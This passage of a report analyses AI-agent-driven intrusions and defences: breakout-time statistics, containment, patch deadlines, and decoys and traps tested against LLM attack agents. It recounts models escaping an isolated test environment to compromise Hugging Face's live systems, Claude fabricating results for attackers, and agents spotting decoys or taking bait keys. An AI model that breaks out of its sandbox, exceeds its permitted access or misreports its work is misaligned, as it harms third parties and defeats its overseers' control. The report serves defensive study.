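The two companies' descriptions of the change are easy to misread. CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, the same figure ReliaQuest published for that year. The time therefore fell by about 40% in CrowdStrike's data and 29% in ReliaQuest's.

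Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. CrowdStrike (2026) presents its average beside an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries using AI, but the fact that both trends occurred in the same year does not show that one caused the other. ReliaQuest credits automation and AI together, and a script without AI can also act within seconds. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* adds a third cause, the growth of cybercrime into an organised industry.

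The average can fall when no attacker gets faster. Suppose intruders with stolen passwords take 20 minutes and all others take 76. If each group accounts for half of intrusions, the average is 48 minutes. If the share with stolen passwords rises to 84%, the average falls to 29 minutes. To measure AI's effect, a company would have to compare intrusions that show signs of AI agents with similar intrusions that don't, matching them by how they began and the type of attacker.

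Both averages are also for 2025, before most of the documented cases of agents operating inside networks, so they may understate how fast such intrusions are now.

### How far to trust the reports

Most organisations that publish these cases sell protection against them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* both announces the November finding and promotes a Google defence product. Unit 42 ends its account of the ransomware attack by offering help from its own service. ReliaQuest uses its breakout figures to argue that only agents can respond in time. Selling protection gives the companies a reason to emphasise speed and autonomy, though not necessarily to invent cases. They also published some details that go against their interests, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude fabricated results for the attackers.

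The attacker claimed during the ransom negotiation to have used frontier models and agent software built for attacks. That claim alone would be weak evidence, because an extortionist has a reason to sound powerful. But Unit 42's investigators also found parallel calls to several models, files used to pass information between agents, and scripts that they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. These findings make the use of agents credible, but they don't show how often the attacker intervened.

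The published cases are also a skewed sample. GTIG and Unit 42 found several of them because someone had left a server exposed, and Anthropic found its case because the attackers used its model. A careful group running a private model could avoid being found in either way. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what share of intrusions agents now carry out.

### An intrusion nobody ordered

Agents have also broken into real systems without an attacker directing them. In a 2026 incident that Cisco Talos describes, OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards deliberately relaxed. While pursuing the test's objective, the models escaped the isolated test environment, combined several real flaws and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

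Both companies disclosed the incident, so the account does not depend on a criminal's claims. The incident shows that models can carry out several stages of an intrusion against a real company without a person choosing the victim. The lack of malice made little practical difference to Hugging Face's defenders during the intrusion.

### Familiar techniques at an unfamiliar pace

An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password and copies a database leaves much the same records as a person would, so a rule that detects either action should still work. Detectors trained on the timing of human attacks are more likely to fail, because agents can make several requests a second, work on many systems in parallel and continue all night.

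The faster pace sometimes helps the defender. Suppose a rule flags any account that contacts more than ten new machines in an hour. An agent that tries 40 machines in ten minutes triggers the rule, while a person who tries them over two eight-hour days averages 2.5 an hour and does not. GTIG says that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces.

But an alert can arrive too late to matter. The best version of the alert ranking that Uetz and colleagues tested had to wait half an hour for later alerts, about as long as the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data took to reach a second system.

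Retraining a detector to look for speed could make it miss agents that work slowly. Its training data would include only agents that somebody caught, probably because they were noisy. An attacker can tell an agent to work slowly on each of 100 networks and still make fast progress overall, whereas a person who works slowly on one network has less time for others. A detector that treats speed as a sign of attack will also raise more false alarms as organisations give their own agents routine work, because those agents log in, search and copy files as fast as an attacker's agents do.

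## Defences against intrusions run with machine learning

Detectors cannot reliably pick out an intruder's agents by their speed, but that speed determines how long a security team has to respond. The team can still prevent the worst damage if:

time to detect + time to investigate + time to contain < time the intruder needs to reach something valuable

### The time budget

Suppose an alert appears five minutes after a break-in, an analyst opens it at once, and cutting off the intruder takes ten minutes. If the investigation takes 75 minutes, the average IT-Online reported, the response is complete 90 minutes after the break-in. The average intruder in CrowdStrike's data reaches a second system after 29 minutes, and would then have 61 minutes to work there and elsewhere before being cut off. In the 27-second case, the analyst would not have had time to read the alert.

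The second system an intruder reaches may hold nothing of value, so defenders who detect breakout may still have time to prevent damage. The intruder in the Unit 42 case took almost ten hours, and a 90-minute response to an early alert would probably have prevented most of the damage. But ReliaQuest's fastest case of data theft in 2025 took six minutes, down from almost four and a half hours the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

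A team can respond faster or make the intruder's path longer. The table shows how early an alert has to come if each move between systems takes 29 minutes.

| Distance to the valuable data | Response takes 85 minutes after the alert | Response takes 5 minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| One move (29 minutes) | No alert is early enough | Within 24 minutes |
| Four moves (116 minutes) | Within 31 minutes | Within 111 minutes |

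Either remedy alone gives the detectors about half an hour, and both together give them almost two hours. Real intruders may make later moves faster than the first, especially if one stolen password opens several systems.

ReliaQuest, which sells AI agents, says that its customers contain threats in an average of four minutes with the agents and 16 hours by hand. Its figures do not show that the two groups of incidents were alike, and customers probably automate the simplest cases first.

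### Controls that work at any speed

Some controls work even if nobody notices the intruder. Phishing-resistant login uses a security key or passkey whose response is valid only for the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can reuse. Under least privilege, each account can open only what its owner needs. In a separated network, a firewall blocks connections between parts of the network, such as office laptops and payroll servers, whether a person tries once or an automated agent tries a thousand times a minute.

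Short-lived credentials belong only partly in this group. A key that expires after an hour is useless to an intruder who finds it in last year's source code. But a key stolen from a running program works immediately, and an agent can do a great deal in an hour.

In the Unit 42 case, no control stopped the agents from using tokens left in the company's source code to enter the system that stored its secrets and take the master administrator credentials. Branch protection did stop them from planting backdoors in Terraform files, which describe how to set up a company's cloud systems. It makes the server refuse changes to the main version of the code unless they meet set conditions, usually approval by another person. An agent with one developer's account can therefore propose any number of changes but cannot approve them. Branch protection would fail against an intruder who controlled a reviewer's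 account or had permission to turn it off.

That is a single incident, but *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) provides a small controlled test of the same idea. A language model with four billion parameters attacked a mock records service whose debugging page leaked a working key. It exported the protected records in all 20 sessions. When the researcher removed the page, the model failed in all 20. The model's instructions specified which pages to try, and a stronger model might have found another way in. Even for this model, 20 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 16%.

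### Cutting off an intruder automatically

Another of Ghifiardi's experiments, on Google's cloud, shows how automatic containment can work:

1. An intruder logs in to a decoy server that no legitimate user needs, and the decoy raises an alert.
2. A program checks that the alert came from the decoy's own address, removes the password the intruder typed, and signs the alert with a secret key.
3. A gateway in front of the real service checks the signature. It rejects alerts that are more than 30 seconds old or that it has already received.
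4. The gateway refuses every request from that client for 15 minutes, even if the client has a valid key.

The attacker received the first refusal at most 303 milliseconds after starting to log in to the decoy. Another client completed all 100 of its requests in the meantime. This was a single run without realistic traffic, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would make mistakes in a company.

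Cutting off one connection may not be enough to remove a real intruder. In Unit 42's case, the agents had set up overlapping ways back in through login keys, cloud identities, build systems and other services. Unit 42 therefore advises companies to revoke credentials, end login sessions, freeze build systems and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. This reasoning is sound, because an agent could use one remaining route to restore the others. But the advice is untested and comes from a vendor, and responding this way to a false alarm would stop much of the company's work.

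Short blocks limit the disruption from false alarms. Twenty wrong blocks a day interrupt work for a total of five hours if each lasts 15 minutes, and 25 hours if each lasts until the end of a 75-minute investigation. But a 15-minute block expires an hour before that investigation ends, which lets a real intruder back in. The team could renew the block if new alerts arrive, or have an analyst briefly check the case before the block expires.

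An attacker could also trigger containment on purpose. Entering wrong passwords for a manager's account may lock the manager out, and small additions to harmless programs made most of the antivirus products discussed earlier raise false alarms. Ghifiardi's gateway rejected forged and replayed alerts and ignored clients' claims to have a different address. These checks do not help when an office shares one internet address, because blocking one person then cuts off everyone.

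AI agents that do legitimate work add another risk. In one experiment, such an agent had the correct key in its instructions but found a key planted as bait, used that instead and lost its access. An attacker might be able to cause this by leaving text that directs a company's agent to the bait, though Ghifiardi did not test this.

A limit on automatic blocks, such as five machines an hour, would stop an attacker from shutting down the company by triggering them. The system should call a person as soon as it reaches the limit. Otherwise an attacker could use up the blocks and then begin the real attack.

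The Indian government's cyber agency advises human approval for critical actions, in CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). How easily someone can undo an action is a reasonable way to decide which actions are critical:

| Action | What it takes to undo | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| End a login session | The user logs in again | Automatic |
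| Block an outside address briefly | The block expires | Automatic |
| Isolate one laptop | An analyst reconnects it | Automatic, up to an hourly limit |
| Suspend an account that programs use | Staff restore it and restart whatever failed | Automatic only if staff know what depends on it |
| Isolate a login server or main database | Staff may need hours to restore normal work | A person decides |
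| Delete files or replace every key | Staff may be unable to recover the files, and every program needs its new key | A person decides |

### Patching quickly without breaking things

Attackers' agents can now turn a patch into a working attack, and governments shortened their patching deadlines in 2026. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, citing AI as one reason. For each flaw, federal agencies must now check whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them.

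| Guidance | Type of flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, binding on US civilian agencies | Exposed, known to be exploited, automatable and gives total control | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| CERT-In, indicative | Known to be exploited, on internet-facing and most important systems | 12 hours where feasible |
| CERT-In, indicative | Critical and exposed to the internet | 1 day |
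| CERT-In, indicative | Critical, on important internal systems | 3 days |
| CERT-In, indicative | High severity | 5 days |

The check for a break-in matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who has already used the flaw. Instead of patching within the three days, agencies can sometimes disable the system or take it off the internet, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. When no patch exists, CERT-In recommends isolating the system, restricting access or switching off the vulnerable feature.

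CISA's deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time to fix one fully was 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

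The directive requires less work than those figures suggest, because it also lets agencies postpone some of it. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A former head of the list still doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the deadline. Wiley Rein also notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, so the three-day deadline does not help the first victims.

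Defenders have tried to use strong models before attackers could, as in Project Glasswing. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI likewise withheld GPT-5.4 from the public while software makers used it to find and fix flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Customers now have many more fixes to install. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier.

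Hurried patching can itself take systems down. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers outages that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week in November 2026. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA outage on patches for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The NSA said only that its network had failed during scheduled maintenance.

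The other outages are weak evidence against fast patching. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and a newly installed router caused the aviation authority's outage. The government and the companies found no evidence of an attack.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the system. Suppose testing takes two days and an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 outage, so skipping the test costs $2,000 on average. If an internet-facing server has a 1% chance per day of a break-in that would cost $500,000, waiting costs about $10,000 on average and the team should patch at once. If the chance for an internal server is 0.02% per day, waiting costs $200 and the team should test first. In both cases, installing the patch on a few machines before the rest reduces the cost of a bad patch.

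### Decoys and traps for agents

Decoys are fake servers, files or passwords that a defender plants to detect intruders. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so any use is a strong sign of an intruder. Decoys might work particularly well against language models, because these models act on the text they find.

An agent can also ignore decoys. Ghifiardi first placed a fake backup file and a fake internal service beside a real leaked key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored the decoys in both of its sessions, read the real key and exported the records in six requests.

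Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. The four-billion-parameter model exported the records in none of 20 sessions, the same result as removing the page altogether. But the fake key also let the gateway detect the intrusion. In 19 of the 20 sessions, the model tried the key and the gateway cut it off.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a more elaborate trap against stronger attackers. Before an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, predicted where attackers would strike and planned fake pages and credentials. A fixed program then watched each visitor. If a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a predicted place, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

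One attacker was Claude Opus 4.8. The other was ARTEX, the framework in the FBI's alert, running on a DeepSeek model. Each application had a real, published flaw that the attackers were not told about. The numbers in the table are counts of applications.

| Attacker | Applications | Compromised without the trap | Compromised with the trap | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the trap | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
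| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 applications in the middle row had no valid run with the trap, but that doesn't explain such a large difference. ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the wrong machine. Planning cost about $2 per application.

It is less clear how much the decoys contributed. The program identified the attacker from an attack on a predicted place in 28 of ARTEX's 51 valid runs, and from contact with something fake in 23. Roh and colleagues did not test a version that simply blocked the attacker at that point, which might have protected the applications just as well. However, an attacker who gets an error message knows to try something else, whereas ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 110 runs across the two versions of the trap.

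The experiment also made attackers easy to track, because each one used its own connection. A real attacker could change address and start again as a new visitor. An automated visitor that followed links was never sent to the copy in 117 runs, but it did not log in, search or upload files as customers do. The program never moves anyone back, so a customer sent to the copy by mistake would keep using a fake application.

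Other designs have had mixed results, according to Roh and colleagues. AgentTrap, which places fake pages beside the vulnerable one, reduced attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare, which builds decoys during the attack, reportedly allowed no real break-ins on 15 applications. Standard decoys may also stop working as attackers learn to recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified open-source decoy systems 19% of the time, and 97% once its instructions listed the signs of a decoy.

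### Testing a defended network with agents

An organisation can test its defences by running an attacking agent against them before an attacker does. Many published tests show only what agents can do when nobody is defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview has completed both of the simulated networks that the AI Security Institute (AISI) used. But those networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise the model for actions that would have raised alerts.

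*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the same simulated networks with and without defending agents. The defenders could change settings, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On two networks, one of six machines and one of 30, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the best arrangement of defenders. On a simulated company network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker threefold.

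A smaller model detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender. Its fast detection didn't help because it locked itself out and failed to replace stolen credentials.

These results probably overstate how well the defenders did. Some defenders had full administrator access to every machine, and the scores counted captured targets and compromised machines but did not count services that a defender broke for ordinary users. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model.

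Tests on more realistic networks are less reassuring for defenders. The consultancy Booz Allen had models attack a defended company network and judged their progress from the network's logs instead of the models' own reports. Only Claude Mythos reached full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The models ran without the supporting software that real attackers would add.

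For most organisations, AISI's test of its own cloud systems is a better example to follow. AISI built a copy with the same defences and detection systems as the original and ran several leading models against it, and every model found something worth fixing. A team that repeats this should record which steps raised an alert and how long the response took, because the response times show whether the defence stays within its time budget.

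### Where a small organisation should start

A company whose staff work 40 hours a week has nobody at their desks for 76% of the time. An intruder's agent can keep running during those hours, so the company should first invest in controls that work unattended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends using automatic updates and, when resources are limited, patching internet-facing systems and key security systems first, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. The agency also warns that some old systems may no longer be viable if nobody can secure them, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. This is expert advice, not the result of a trial, but automatic updates cost little and a small company rarely has the staff to test each patch.

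The company should then require phishing-resistant login for email and administrator accounts, remove passwords and keys from shared files and code, and take anything off the internet that does not need to be there. It should also keep a backup that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot delete, and practise restoring from it.

After that, it could pay an outside service to watch its systems at night, with written permission to isolate a laptop or end a login session without calling anyone. Once someone is there to respond to the alert it triggers, a fake password in a file that nobody uses is cheap to add. Elaborate traps and defending agents can wait, because they need skilled staff and the evidence for them comes from laboratories.
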